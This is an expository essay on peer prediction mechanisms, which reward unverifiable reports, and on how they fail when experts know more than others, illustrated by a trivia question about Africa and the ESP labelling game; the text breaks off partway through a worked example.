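# Peer prediction and why it fails when some agents know more than others

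## How peer prediction pays for answers that cannot be checked

Peer prediction is a family of methods for rewarding people for information that nobody can verify. These methods pay each person based on both their own answer and the answer of someone else who faced the same question. Economists and computer scientists have developed them since the early 2000s, mostly for online reviews, paid image labelling and coursework grading. They call the underlying problem information elicitation without verification.

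Product reviews are hard to check. A buyer knows how often her washing machine has broken down, but the shop that collects the reviews does not, and there may be no fact about whether a restaurant is pleasant. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) distinguished two difficulties in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, the paper that gave peer prediction its name: buyers write too few reviews, because a careful review takes time and benefits only other people, and those who do write may shade what they say, out of kindness or for fear that a seller will retaliate. Image labels are also hard to check. Frongillo and Witkowski (2017) point out in *A Geometric Perspective on Minimal Peer Prediction* that a worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, can save effort by typing a word as generic as "animal" under every photograph. The customer can discover this only by looking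 through the pictures, which is the work the customer hired the worker to do.

Peer prediction is meant for questions whose correct answer (the ground truth) cannot be checked. If the truth will be known, scoring people against it is much better than scoring them against their peers' answers. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 mechanisms, recommends using the truth whenever possible and notes that even a small chance of a later check is enough to make honesty the best strategy.

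### Signals, reports and equilibrium

An agent is whoever answers the question, usually a person but in some later applications an AI model. Her signal is what she privately observes or believes, and her report is what she tells the mechanism, the set of rules that turns answers into payments. Payments can depend only on reports, so the mechanism's designer must choose payments that make agents want their reports to match their signals. An agent's peer is another agent whose report is used to score her.

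Suppose a hotel is either good or bad. Each guest has a high or a low experience, and good hotels produce high experiences more often than bad ones, but not always. Most models of peer prediction assume a common prior, meaning that all agents start with the same beliefs about how many hotels are good and how often each type pleases its guests. The agents differ only in the experience they had. After her stay, a guest uses Bayes' rule to update her beliefs about the hotel and, more importantly here, about what the next guest will experience.

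Peer prediction guarantees a truthful equilibrium, in which honest reporting is each agent's best choice provided the others are honest. The equilibrium is strict if honest reporting earns the agent more than any other report would. The others' honesty matters because a peer's report can stand in for the truth only if it contains some information, and a random report contains none.

### Proper scoring rules

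Peer prediction relies on an older tool from the evaluation of forecasts. Suppose an agent states a probability y that some event will happen. Paying her y if the event happens and 1 − y if it does not can give her a reason to exaggerate. If she believes the probability is 0.6, she expects to receive 0.6y + 0.4(1 − y) = 0.4 + 0.2y, which is largest at y = 1, so she claims to be certain.

A proper scoring rule is a formula under which stating one's real probability maximises the expected score. The quadratic rule is

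R(y, ω) = 1 − (y − ω)²

and the logarithmic rule is

R(y, ω) = ln y if the event happens, ln(1 − y) if it does not.

Under the quadratic rule, an agent who believes p but states y lowers their expected score by (p − y)², so the loss grows with the distance from the honest forecast. The logarithmic rule also penalizes every dishonest forecast, but its scores have no lower limit, so an agent who puts a probability close to zero on something that then happens can lose any amount. The designer can multiply all scores under either rule by a positive number or add a constant without changing the incentive to be honest. Frongillo and Waggoner observe in *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation* that proper scoring rules are the same mathematical object as the loss functions of machine learning.

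### Output agreement

The simplest way to use a peer, output agreement, involves no forecast. It pays two agents when their reports match and nothing otherwise. Frongillo and Witkowski state that it rewards honesty exactly when each agent, whatever signal she receives, thinks that signal is the most likely one for her peer. In symbols, p(s|s) > p(s′|s) for every signal s and every other signal s′, where p(s′|s) is the probability that an agent with signal s gives to her peer having s′.

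Ordinary situations violate this condition. Miller and colleagues describe an eBay buyer who has a bad experience with a seller with an excellent record. The experience lowers her opinion of the seller somewhat, but she still expects the next buyer to be satisfied. If she is paid for agreeing with that buyer's report, she will report that she was satisfied too.

Even where the condition appears to hold, it can be fragile. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) studies agents who observe a number, such as an essay's quality on a fine scale, but can report only "high" or "low". In its main example, the number is the sum of two standard normal variables, one shared by all agents and one private to each. Suppose a teacher asks agents to report "high" whenever their number exceeds 0.1. An agent who sees 0.11 believes her peer has slightly less than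 an even chance of exceeding 0.1, so she does better to report "low". Once agents just above the line report "low", the line has in effect moved up, and agents just above the new line have the same reason to switch. This continues until everybody reports "low" whatever they saw. A line at exactly zero, the centre of the distribution, is an equilibrium, but even a tiny disturbance starts the same drift.

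### The mechanism of Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser

Miller and colleagues kept the comparison with a peer but dropped the reward for matching. Their mechanism uses an agent's report to predict the peer's report, and pays the agent according to how accurate that prediction is.

1. The designer has, before anyone reports, the joint distribution of the agents' signals: how common each type of product is, and how often each type produces each signal. From this the mechanism computes, for every possible signal s, the forecast g(·|s) that an agent with signal s ought to make of her peer's signal.
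2. Each agent reports a signal and nothing else. Mechanisms that ask for no more than this are called minimal.
3. The mechanism assigns the agent a peer and replaces her report a with the corresponding forecast g(·|a).
4. It scores this forecast against the peer's actual report with a strictly proper scoring rule, and pays the agent the score.

To see why honesty is an equilibrium, suppose the peer is honest. An agent with signal s then believes that her peer's report follows the distribution g(·|s). Each report she could make selects a forecast of the peer's report, and reporting s selects g(·|s). A strictly proper scoring rule gives her the highest expected score for the forecast that equals her belief, so she reports s. She does not need to calculate anything, as long as she trusts the mechanism to update as she would have.

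The argument requires stochastic relevance, the condition that different signals lead an agent to different forecasts of a peer's signal. If two signals led to the same forecast, reporting either would earn the same score, and the agent would have no reason to prefer the true one. With two signals and the quadratic rule, the advantage of honesty over lying is (g(h|h) − g(h|l))², where g(h|s) is the forecast probability that the peer has signal h when the agent has signal s. This is positive exactly when the two forecasts differ. Miller and colleagues show that if types of product differ in the signals they generate, the condition fails only by numerical coincidence. Zhang and Chen (2014), in *Elicitability and Knowledge-Free Elicitation with Peer Prediction*, prove that if two of an agent's signals imply the same beliefs about everyone else's, no mechanism can make her strictly prefer to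 tell them apart, because any given report earns her the same in expectation after either signal.

### A minority opinion, worked through

*Proper Scoring Rules & Peer Prediction*, a lecture by Witkowski (2015), gives an example in which 30% of hotels are good and 70% are bad. A guest has a high experience (signal h) with probability 0.6 at a good hotel and 0.1 at a bad one, so 25% of all stays are high. A guest who receives h raises her probability that the hotel is good from 0.3 to 0.72, and estimates the chance that her peer also receives h as 0.72 × 0.6 + 0.28 × 0.1 = 0.46. A guest who receives l estimates that chance as 0.18.

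The guest with the high experience therefore expects her peer to disagree with her, which Witkowski calls holding a minority opinion. If output agreement pays $2 for a match, she earns $0.92 on average by reporting h and $1.08 by reporting l. The peer-prediction mechanism turns a report of h into a forecast of 0.46 that her peer will report h, and a report of l into a forecast of 0.18. Her real belief is 0.46, so she earns more on average by honestly reporting h.

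| Signal | Report | Expected payment, output agreement ($2 per match) | Expected quadratic score, peer prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | h (honest) | $0.92 | 0.752 |
| h | l | $1.08 | 0.673 |
| l | l (honest) | $1.64 | 0.852 |
| l | h | $0.36 | 0.774 |

The logarithmic rule also ranks honesty above lying after a high experience, with scores of −0.69 and −0.90. So an agent's expectation that she will be outvoted is not enough to make peer prediction fail. The forecast that the mechanism attaches to h is below one half, so it already accounts for the disagreement she expects.

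The same payments can also compensate guests for the effort of paying attention. A guest who notices nothing about her stay does best to report l every time, which earns her 0.808 points on average, while one who pays attention and reports honestly earns 0.827. If attention costs her ten cents, the designer has to pay a little over $5 per point to make it worthwhile, and can subtract a constant from every payment to reduce the total.

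There are equilibria besides honest reporting, and often one of them pays more. In this example, if every guest reports l regardless of her stay, each earns 0.968, which is more than they earn by reporting honestly. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) lists such equilibria as one of the two main limitations of the original method, along with the need to know the common prior in advance. Miller and colleagues suggested choosing the peer at random after the reports are in, which makes it harder for two agents to collude but doesn't stop everyone from following the same convention. They also noted that if agents fund one another's payments, the group as a whole cannot gain by colluding.

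People do find the lucrative equilibria. Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which Mechanical Turk workers played a simple peer-prediction game over many rounds and soon coordinated on untruthful reports that paid better than honest ones. A control group paid a fixed fee was more honest. The set-up favoured this result because players could learn from repetition, and because telling the truth took no effort, so workers on the fixed fee had no reason to shirk.

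### What the designer has to know

The proof assumes that the agents share a prior, that the designer knows it, and that the agents are alike in ability, meaning that their signals come from the same distribution for a given type of product. Frongillo and Witkowski illustrate the first two assumptions with a survey on illegal drugs. Every participant who uses drugs would have to believe, say, that 40% of participants do, every participant who does not would have to believe that 20% do, and the designer would have to know both figures. But Lehmann points to published datasets in which respondents start from very different priors.

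The mechanism works even if an agent's beliefs differ somewhat from the designer's. Under the quadratic rule, an agent picks the forecast on the menu closest to her own belief. In the hotel example, the menu consists of 0.46 and 0.18, with a midpoint of 0.32, so a guest is honest as long as her belief about her peer is above 0.32 after a high experience and below it after a low one.

Miller and colleagues proposed estimating the prior from past ratings. In *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior* (2012), Witkowski and Parkes objected that this assumes the honesty the mechanism is meant to produce. If people rated honestly in the past without any incentive, no mechanism was needed, and if they did not, their ratings are no guide to the prior. The objection is slightly overstated, since a history that is only roughly honest may still put the forecasts on the right side of the midpoint. But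 the designer cannot tell whether the history is good enough.

Witkowski and Parkes' own solution is to ask each agent for two forecasts. Before her stay, the agent states the probability that another guest will have a high experience, and afterward she states it again. If the probability has gone up, the mechanism infers that her signal was high, and if it has gone down, that it was low. It infers her peer's signal in the same way and scores both of her forecasts against it. This allows each agent to have her own private prior, which the designer never learns. The mechanism needs the first forecast to interpret the second. In one of their examples, a second forecast of 0.34 could come from a disappointed optimist or a pleased pessimist.

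To gain this freedom, the designer must ask agents two questions instead of one and reach them before they have seen anything, and the method handles only signals with two values. Other mechanisms still assume a common prior but don't require the designer to know it. The designer instead either asks agents to predict everyone's answers, as in the Bayesian truth serum, or compares reports across many similar tasks.

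### Honest reports, correct reports and unequal agents

In peer prediction, "truthful" means only that an agent's report matches her signal, and Zhang and Chen stress that the word makes sense only relative to the question the designer asks. A guest who has a pleasant stay at a bad hotel and says so is truthful, even though her report is misleading. If such accidents are independent, the designer can collect many truthful reports so that the errors cancel out. How well this works, and whether agents stay truthful at all, depends on how they differ in what they know. Such differences are called heterogeneous expertise, and they cover three separate situations that the hotel example can illustrate.

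Agents may have different error rates. A guest who always recognises a good hotel expects an ordinary peer to report h with probability 0.6 if the hotel is good and 0.1 if it is bad. She remains honest because 0.6 is above the 0.32 threshold and 0.1 is below it. Suppose instead that a guest observes poorly, and has a high experience in 40% of good hotels and 30% of bad ones. Even after signal h, she expects her peer to report h with probability only 0.28, so she will report l whatever her experience. In this case, the mechanism loses the weaker agent's information. Agarwal, Mandal and colleagues (2020) address such differences in *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Users* by sorting users into clusters.

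Equally good observers may still have different beliefs about others. Suppose a guest thinks that 10% of hotels are good, not 30%. After a high experience, she gives her peer a 0.30 chance of having one too. This is just below the midpoint, so she reports l. Miller and colleagues anticipated this problem with the example of a grant reviewer who recognises the names on her panel and concludes that 70% of the members are economists, which the designer does not know. They proposed letting such agents report their beliefs about others alongside their signals. The two-stage mechanism of Witkowski and Parkes is a less demanding way to handle these differences in belief.

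The hardest case is when the less informed agents share an error. Suppose a bad hotel has an impressive lobby, and nine guests in ten judge by the lobby and report h. One guest has found mould behind the wardrobe. Her signal is l, but she expects her peer to report h with probability 0.9. Of the two available forecasts, 0.46 is much closer to her belief than 0.18, so she reports h. The guest with the minority opinion also expected her peer to disagree, but the designer's distribution allowed for that disagreement and does not account for the lobby's effect here. The expert in effect has two signals, one about the hotel and one about how other people will judge it, and she maximizes her expected payment by reporting according to the second.

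Miller and colleagues recognised the pattern in an older economic model of "yes men", subordinates who can guess what the boss will think. They conceded that no scoring function lets the designer recover such a person's own view from the report. Collecting more reports does not help, because the ordinary guests, though honest, are all wrong in the same direction.

In *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) argue that earlier work on unequal agents largely missed cases where less expert agents are systematically biased, because it modelled lower expertise only as a noisier signal. Their first example is the trivia question "Which US state is closest to Africa?" Most people answer Florida, while experts answer Maine.

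## Which US state is closest to Africa? Why an expert is paid to say Florida

Anyone can look up which US state is closest to Africa, so the question makes it easy to see when a peer prediction scheme pays for the wrong answer. Kong and Schoenebeck pose it as a multiple-choice question with all 50 states as options. An agent can pick a state at random, make the plausible guess of Florida, or look up the answer. They add that even agents who know the answer is Maine may report Florida, because they expect most other people to do so. Their example has no numbers, and whether an expert gains by lying depends on the numbers and the payment scheme.

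### The geography

The question circulates as trivia, and the University of Washington's *What U.S. state is closest to Africa (geographically)?* gives the answer as Maine. Robert Allison, who works for a statistical software company, saw the claim on Reddit and checked it in SAS's *Myth busting* (2021). Allison computed the distance over the Earth's surface between every point on each state's map outline and every point on each African country's outline, which came to several million pairs. The shortest distance was from Maine.

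Telangana Today's *Which US State is the closest to Africa?* (2021) gives the distance from Quoddy Head in Maine to El Beddouza in Morocco as about 3,154 miles (5,076 km). Business Insider's *Which US state is closest to Africa?* gives the distance from Singer Island in Florida to Guerguerat in Western Sahara as about 4,085 miles. Florida is therefore more than 900 miles farther from Africa than Maine is. Cape Hatteras in North Carolina (3,625 miles) and Cape Cod in Massachusetts (3,332 miles) are also closer than Florida.

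The post explains that Allison's first instinct was wrong because much of Africa lies north of the equator, at the same latitudes as the United States. Many people picture Africa in the southern hemisphere, so the south-eastern states look nearest.

The problem arises when many people make the same wrong guess. Suppose instead that 20% of a crowd know the answer is Maine and the other 80% spread their guesses evenly over the remaining 49 states. Each wrong state then attracts less than 2% of the crowd, so an expert who earns money for agreeing with a peer does best to say Maine. But Kong and Schoenebeck remark that some false answers are more appealing than others, and that Kansas is an unlikely one.

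### Output agreement with 20% experts

Suppose 20% of a large crowd are experts who know the answer is Maine, and the other 80% are guessers who believe it is Florida. Nobody considers any other state. An agent's signal is the state she believes is closest. These numbers, and all those that follow, are made up for illustration.

Under output agreement, an expert who says Maine matches a random peer 20% of the time if the other experts are honest. If she says Florida, she matches 80% of the time, so at a dollar per match, honesty costs her 60 cents on average. Honesty pays better only if experts make up more than half of the crowd. Once the other experts switch to Florida too, Maine matches nobody, and the designer receives a unanimous wrong answer even though one person in five knew the right one.

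An expert majority does not make everybody honest either. If 60% of the crowd are experts and everyone knows it, the experts say Maine, and the guessers say it too, even though they don't believe it. Both groups are honest only if each thinks its own answer is the most common. Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017), in *Peer Truth Serum*, call such beliefs self-dominating and note that the agents need not share a prior. An expert who thinks everybody has heard about Maine satisfies this condition until she learns what other people think.

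### The scoring-rule mechanism when everyone knows the share

Miller and colleagues' mechanism converts each report into a forecast of the peer's report and scores that forecast. It does not inherently favor the popular answer, but it works only if the two possible reports lead to different forecasts.

Suppose that everyone, including the designer, knows that 20% of people are experts and that one agent's expertise is independent of another's. Then an agent's report implies a 0.20 chance that her peer says Maine, whether she reports Maine or Florida. Under the quadratic rule, both reports earn 0.84 on average. Stochastic relevance fails, so an expert has no financial reason to prefer the truth, and if looking up the answer takes even a minute, she has a reason not to look it up.

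Miller and colleagues argue that such a failure could only be a coincidence, assuming there are several types of product, each with its own distribution of signals. But a single question with a known share of experts has only one type, so here the failure is certain. A better formula would not help, because Zhang and Chen showed that no mechanism can strictly separate two signals that imply the same thing about everyone else's signals.

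The independence assumption, which is easy to overlook, fails in a group of ten that contains exactly two experts. An expert then knows that one of her nine possible peers is an expert, while a guesser knows that two of hers are. The forecasts are now 0.11 and 0.22, so answering honestly earns an extra 0.012. This advantage shrinks toward zero as the group grows.

### When nobody knows how common the knowledge is

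Stochastic relevance returns if the agents and the designer are unsure how many people know the fact. Let the share of experts be 10% or 30% with equal chance, so that it is still 20% on average. An expert can now treat her own knowledge as evidence that the fact is fairly well known. Bayes' rule raises her probability for the 30% share from 0.5 to 0.75, and she estimates the chance that her peer says Maine as

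0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.25.

A guesser lowers the probability of the 30% share to 0.4375, so her estimate is 0.1875. The designer can make the same calculations, so the mechanism assigns a forecast of 0.25 to a report of Maine and 0.1875 to a report of Florida.

An expert now expects a quadratic score of 0.8125 if she is honest and 0.8086 if she says Florida. The difference is the square of the gap between the forecasts, 0.0625² ≈ 0.004. A guesser gains the same small amount by honestly saying Florida. Kong and Schoenebeck call the idea behind earlier mechanisms a "clever majority vote". That description fits output agreement but is too harsh here, because the expert still expects a higher score for telling the truth even though she thinks three peers in four will contradict her.

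The margin is so thin, though, that the designer has to pay $256 per point to make honesty worth one dollar to the expert. Her payment then varies by $128 depending on which state her peer names. Miller and colleagues suggest reducing this risk by averaging an agent's scores over many peers. Averaging removes the luck of drawing a particular peer, but the share could still turn out to be 30%, in which case the expert's average score for saying Maine is about 0.79 instead of 0.89.

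This version also gives a guesser no reason to look up the answer. Suppose she looks it up and finds that it is Maine. She has learned nothing about how many other people know this, so she still puts the chance that her peer says Maine at 0.1875. That is the forecast attached to Florida, so she still says Florida. Only someone who already knew the answer can treat her knowledge as evidence that others know it too.

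Agents also earn less when they all give the right answer than when they all give the wrong one. Each agent scores 0.965 if everyone says Florida, but 0.4375 if everyone looks up the answer and says Maine, because the mechanism treats every report of Maine as a forecast that the peer will probably say Florida.

### An expert who knows how tempting Florida is

So far, the expert has based her view of other people only on knowing the answer herself. A real expert probably knows more. She may remember making the same mistake, or suspect that nobody would ask the question if the obvious answer were right. Suppose she therefore thinks that only one peer in ten will say Maine, but the mechanism doesn't account for her reasoning and still uses 0.25 for Maine and 0.1875 for Florida.

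Under the quadratic rule, this expert's expected loss is the squared difference between the forecast and her belief:

- (0.25 − 0.10)² = 0.0225 if she reports Maine
- (0.1875 − 0.10)² ≈ 0.0077 if she reports Florida.

She loses less by reporting Florida, so she lies.

The belief at which an agent switches follows from setting the two losses against each other. Let q be her probability that the peer says Maine. She prefers to report Maine if

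(0.25 − q)² < (0.1875 − q)².

Expanding both sides and cancelling q² gives 0.0625 − 0.5q < 0.03516 − 0.375q, which simplifies to q > 0.21875, the midpoint between the two forecasts. The expected gain from saying Maine instead of Florida is 0.125 × (q − 0.21875), or about +0.004 for an expert who believes q is 0.25 and −0.015 for one who believes it is 0.10. The better-informed expert therefore loses almost four times as much by being honest as the other expert gains.

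Changing the scoring rule makes little difference. The threshold is about 0.218 under the logarithmic rule, and under every strictly proper rule it lies between the two forecasts, well above 0.10. The expert's estimate also assumes that other experts are honest. If they share her view of the crowd and act on it, even fewer peers will say Maine.

Miller and colleagues hoped that agents with extra information would often be unable to exploit it. A film reviewer may know something about other viewers, but if the mechanism computes its forecasts from a long history of ratings she has never seen, she cannot tell which false report would help her. The Africa question, however, has only two answers, and an expert who knows that Florida is the popular one can tell that falsely reporting it would help.

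| Scheme and crowd | Expert's probability that her peer says Maine | Expected payment or score for Maine | Expected payment or score for Florida | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output agreement ($1 per match), 20% experts | 0.20 | $0.20 | $0.80 | Each agent thinks her own answer is her peer's likeliest |
| Scoring rule, share known to be 20% | 0.20 | 0.840 | 0.840 | Stochastic relevance |
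| Scoring rule, share 10% or 30% | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.809 | None |
| Scoring rule, expert knows Florida's appeal | 0.10 | 0.888 | 0.902 | The agent's belief about her peer is the one the designer computed |

### Minority answers and unexpected beliefs

The experts who believe 0.25 and 0.10 both know they are in the minority, so this cannot explain why only one of them lies. Their knowledge changes their expectations of others in opposite directions. Before anyone answers, the chance that a random agent says Maine is 0.20. One expert raises that estimate to 0.25, and the other lowers it to 0.10.

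Faltings and colleagues define a condition that captures this difference. They call an agent's beliefs self-predicting if receiving her signal increases the probability she gives to a peer having that same signal by a larger factor than the probability of any other. The expert who gives a probability of 0.25 to a peer having the signal Maine has multiplied Maine's probability by 1.25 and Florida's by 0.94, so she meets the condition even though she expects to disagree with her peer. The expert who gives it 0.10 has halved Maine's probability and raised Florida's by an eighth, so she does not meet it.

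Their own mechanism, the peer truth serum, pays for a match in inverse proportion to how common the answer is. If 20% of past reports said Maine and 80% said Florida, a match on Maine might pay $5 and a match on Florida $1.25. The expected payments are then as follows.

| Expert's probability that her peer says Maine | Expected payment for Maine | Expected payment for Florida |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $1.25 | $0.94 |
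| 0.20 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| 0.10 | $0.50 | $1.13 |

The higher payment for a rare answer keeps a member of a minority honest if her beliefs are of the expected kind, but not the expert who thinks Maine is rarer than past reports suggest. The serum fails here even though Faltings and colleagues designed it to tolerate a good deal of disagreement. They wrote that they knew of no scenario where one could reasonably assume that all agents with the same signal end up with the same beliefs, and they let each agent revise her beliefs in her own way, provided the result is self-predicting.

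The original method assumes what Lehmann calls the "common-prior-single-signal" case, which Lehmann doubts occurs in most real applications. The Africa question shows why the single-signal assumption matters as much as the common prior. The expert knows where Africa is and how people go wrong about it. The model accounts only for her knowledge of geography, but her payment depends more on her knowledge of other people's mistakes.

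### Could the designer use what the experts believe?

Suppose the designer learns that experts put the chance of another person saying Maine at 0.10, while guessers put it at 0.1875. The mechanism can then attach those forecasts to the two reports. The threshold falls to 0.14375, agents with beliefs below it report Maine, and the expert gains about 0.008 by telling the truth. A report of Maine now counts as a forecast that fewer people will say Maine, which is correct if only the experts realise how rare their knowledge is.

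So knowing the experts' beliefs can repair the scheme, provided those beliefs are sufficiently alike. Frongillo and Witkowski prove that every minimal mechanism divides the possible beliefs about a peer into regions, one for each answer, and that an agent is honest only if her belief lies in the region for her signal. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) gives the same condition, that beliefs "need to fall into the correct regions". With two answers, the regions are the intervals on either side of a threshold. If some experts believe 0.10 and others believe 0.25, the guessers' belief of 0.1875 lies between them, so no threshold separates the guessers from all the experts. Any minimal mechanism that makes Maine the best report for all the experts therefore makes it the best report for the guessers too.

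The problem is worse if a guesser finds Florida so obvious that she also gives Maine a chance of 0.10. She and the expert then expect the same payment from any given report, so they have the same best report, and at most one of them is honest. Faltings and colleagues use this argument to prove that no minimal mechanism can be truthful for all possible priors. Even a designer who knew exactly what both agents believe about their peers could not avoid the problem.

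Finding out the agents' beliefs is also difficult in practice. To choose the right forecasts, the designer has to know that the people who say Maine are the ones who understand the crowd's mistake, and a designer who knows that has little need to ask the question. Past data would help only if they showed what people who give each answer expect others to say, and a new question has no such data. Miller and colleagues describe a similar problem: when a new grant programme covers a topic that has attracted few proposals, the programme officer and the reviewers may start with different expectations.

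The remaining option, proposed by Miller and colleagues, is to ask each agent for her beliefs about others alongside her signal. The designer needs both because a forecast of 0.10 for Maine could come from an expert who understands the crowd or a guesser who is sure of Florida. Miller and colleagues also suggest widening the questions until an agent has no unreported information that would help predict her peer's report. A restaurant guide, for example, can ask about food, decor and service separately. For the Africa question, the designer could ask both which state is closest and which looks closest.

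When experts know more than guessers about how the crowd will answer, a mechanism can use that knowledge by asking extra questions. The Bayesian truth serum asks agents to predict how others will answer, and Kong and Schoenebeck's mechanism asks better-informed agents what less-informed ones would say. An expert can then answer "Maine" and report separately that most people will say Florida. The extra questions make these mechanisms less simple than a minimal one, and they cannot help when experts and guessers have identical beliefs about everyone else, as they do when the share of experts is known and expertise is independent across agents.

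## The ESP Game: why players label a woodcock "bird"

An expert labeling a picture can hide what she knows by choosing a vaguer word. Her label is still true, unlike the answer that Florida is closest to Africa. Players choose between precise and vague words in the ESP Game, which von Ahn and Dabbish introduced in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (2004). The game shows two strangers the same picture, and they score points once both have typed the same word, which becomes a label for the picture.

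The partners cannot communicate, and they have two and a half minutes to agree on as many of 15 pictures as they can. They are told only to "think like each other", not to describe the picture. But the picture is all they have in common, so the easiest way to match is to type something related to it. In the game's first four months, 13,630 people produced almost 1.3 million labels. Von Ahn and Dabbish then showed 20 pictures, each with its first six labels, to 15 people who had not played the game. On average, these raters said they would use 5.1 of the six labels to describe the picture to someone who could not see it, and they found only 1.7% of the labels irrelevant.

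The labels are accurate, but often vague. To get more specific ones, the game makes each agreed word taboo, so later pairs may not type it for that picture. But Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber (2009), in *Rethinking the ESP Game*, found that players of Google's version often moved on to synonyms and colours instead. Of the pictures labelled "guy", 81% also had the label "man", and over 10% of taboo words were colours. They note that a player who recognises an oak has a better chance of matching with "tree", "leaves" or "green" than with "oak".

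Robertson and colleagues also wrote a program that played without seeing the pictures. It guessed the next label from the taboo words alone, so if "car" and "suv" were taboo, it tried "wheels", "vehicle" and "truck". It matched its human partner on 69% of all pictures and on 81% of those with at least one taboo word. The researchers give no match rate for pairs of humans, so we can't tell whether the program played as well as a person. But players can evidently agree on many labels without learning anything from the picture.

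One explanation is that "bird" takes less effort. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game* (Jain and Parkes, 2013) models players who choose between thinking only of common words (low effort) and thinking of all relevant words (high effort). If every match scores the same and players want to match quickly, it is an equilibrium for both to choose low effort and type the most common words first. If rare words score sufficiently more, and word frequencies roughly follow the pattern of English, it is an equilibrium for both to choose high effort and type the rarest words first. This solution assumes that either player could think of the rare word if she tried, so a bonus for "woodcock" doesn't help a birdwatcher whose partner has never heard of one.

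### What both players know

The woodcock example comes from Waggoner and Chen's *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (2014). A player who recognises the woodcock may type "bird" because her partner may not know its name. Waggoner and Chen ask what information a designer can count on getting from players who reason like this.

Their model starts with a set of possible states of the world, each a full description of everything relevant. Each player has a partition, which groups together the states she cannot tell apart. When a state occurs, she learns which group contains it, and this is her signal. The players share a prior over the states and know one another's partitions.

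Suppose a picture shows a dachshund, some other dog or a cat. Alice can tell all three apart, but Bob cannot tell dachshunds from other dogs. Their partitions are

- Alice: {dachshund}, {other dog}, {cat}
- Bob: {dachshund, other dog}, {cat}.

A fact is common knowledge if both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on. In the model, common knowledge is the finest partition that is coarser than every player's, where "coarser" means that each of its groups is made up of whole groups from each player's partition. We can find the group containing any state by adding every state that either player would confuse with it, then repeating this for the added states until there are none left to add. Bob confuses the dachshund with the other dog, so they belong to the same group. Neither player confuses a dog with a cat, so the common-knowledge partition is {dachshund, other dog}, {cat},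 the same as Bob's.

Now suppose the designer asks for the most specific label that a player is sure of. If the picture shows a dachshund, Alice's honest answer is "dachshund", but the answer based on common knowledge is "dog". Waggoner and Chen prove that output agreement always has a strict equilibrium in which players give the common-knowledge answer. Their theorem covers any question with a single correct answer for given beliefs, and any payment that falls as the distance between the two reports grows. The proof is short:

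1. Both players always know which common-knowledge group the true state belongs to, because each group is made up of whole groups from their own partitions.
2. They can therefore both work out the correct answer for someone who knows only that group, and they arrive at the same answer.
3. If both report it, the distance between their reports is zero and they earn the maximum. A player who reports anything else increases the distance and earns less.

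The third step requires the reports to agree, but not to be accurate. Alice and Bob would also be in a strict equilibrium if they called every dog "cat" and every cat "dog". The accurate equilibrium is more likely only because the question suggests it.

### What no mechanism can guarantee

Waggoner and Chen also prove that no mechanism can guarantee a strict equilibrium based on finer information than common knowledge, unless it restricts what the players may know. In the Alice and Bob example, Bob sees the same thing whether or not the dog is a dachshund, so Alice's two signals give her the same beliefs about his signal. As in Zhang and Chen's proof, no payment rule can then make her strictly prefer to report them differently, even if the designer asks for forecasts as well as labels, or knows both partitions. In *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, an earlier version of the work,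 Waggoner and Chen (2013) describe expert knowledge as "the exact difficulty" in this kind of problem.

The theorem rules out a guarantee for every possible set of partitions, but a mechanism may still do better for some of them. In the hotel example, any combination of good and bad experiences can occur, so no guest's experience is common knowledge, and output agreement guarantees the designer nothing beyond the prior. The mechanism of Miller and colleagues still gets guests to report their experiences, on the assumption that each experience implies a different forecast of the next guest's. Alice's extra knowledge about the dog, however, does not give her a different forecast of Bob's signal.

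The theorem also concerns only strict incentives. A flat fee makes honesty exactly as profitable as any other report, and many people are honest if lying earns them nothing extra. The theorem does not apply if the designer can check even a few answers.

Common knowledge depends on who is playing, so another solution is to pair experts with each other. If both players can recognise a woodcock and know this about each other, the bird's name is common knowledge between them. Von Ahn and Dabbish proposed "theme rooms" for this purpose, such as an art room where players might label a painting with the artist's name. The designer then has to find the experts and send them the right pictures. Labels from the general game may be good enough for selecting the pictures. Even so, two birdwatchers who both type "bird" first will match on it unless it is already taboo.

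### Equilibria that reveal nothing

Players can also agree without using the picture. Von Ahn and Dabbish worried that a popular website might tell everyone to type "a" for every image. Waggoner and Chen call a strategy uninformative if a player's reports follow the same distribution whatever she sees. They prove that a mechanism has an equilibrium in such strategies exactly when the same game without signals has a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Every game with finitely many players and possible reports has one. A designer who offers a fixed list of answers therefore cannot avoid uninformative equilibria, and Waggoner and Chen found no mechanism in the literature that avoids them.

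This result does not imply that players will find such an equilibrium, or that it will reward them more than honesty would, although one did in the hotel example. The ESP Game also guards against cheating by pairing players at random, so cheats rarely meet others who use the same strategy. If the average time to agree falls sharply, the operator can suspect that many players are using the same strategy and replace many partners with recordings of earlier games. The operator can also ban players from repeating a word within a session, and accept a label only after several pairs have agreed on it.

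Waggoner and Chen suggest adding a trusted player, perhaps in one game out of a thousand, who always gives the common-knowledge answer. If payment depends on an exact match, this is too rare to break up an established convention, because a player who types "a" along with everybody else still matches in 999 games out of 1,000.

### When each player reasons about the other

Waggoner and Chen consider how players might reach the common-knowledge equilibrium without talking. They imagine a player who first considers answering honestly, then works out her partner's best response to that, then her own best response to his, and so on. They give an example with three states in which this reasoning goes wrong. Alice and Bob now have different partitions and must answer a yes-or-no question.

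| State | Probability | Correct answer | Who confuses it with another state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | Yes | Bob, with state 2 |
| 2 | 0.35 | No | Bob, with state 1; Alice, with state 3 |
| 3 | 0.25 | No | Alice, with state 2 |

The confusions link all three states, so the players' only common knowledge is the prior, which gives "no" a probability of 0.60. Alice always knows the correct answer because she can tell state 1 from the other two.

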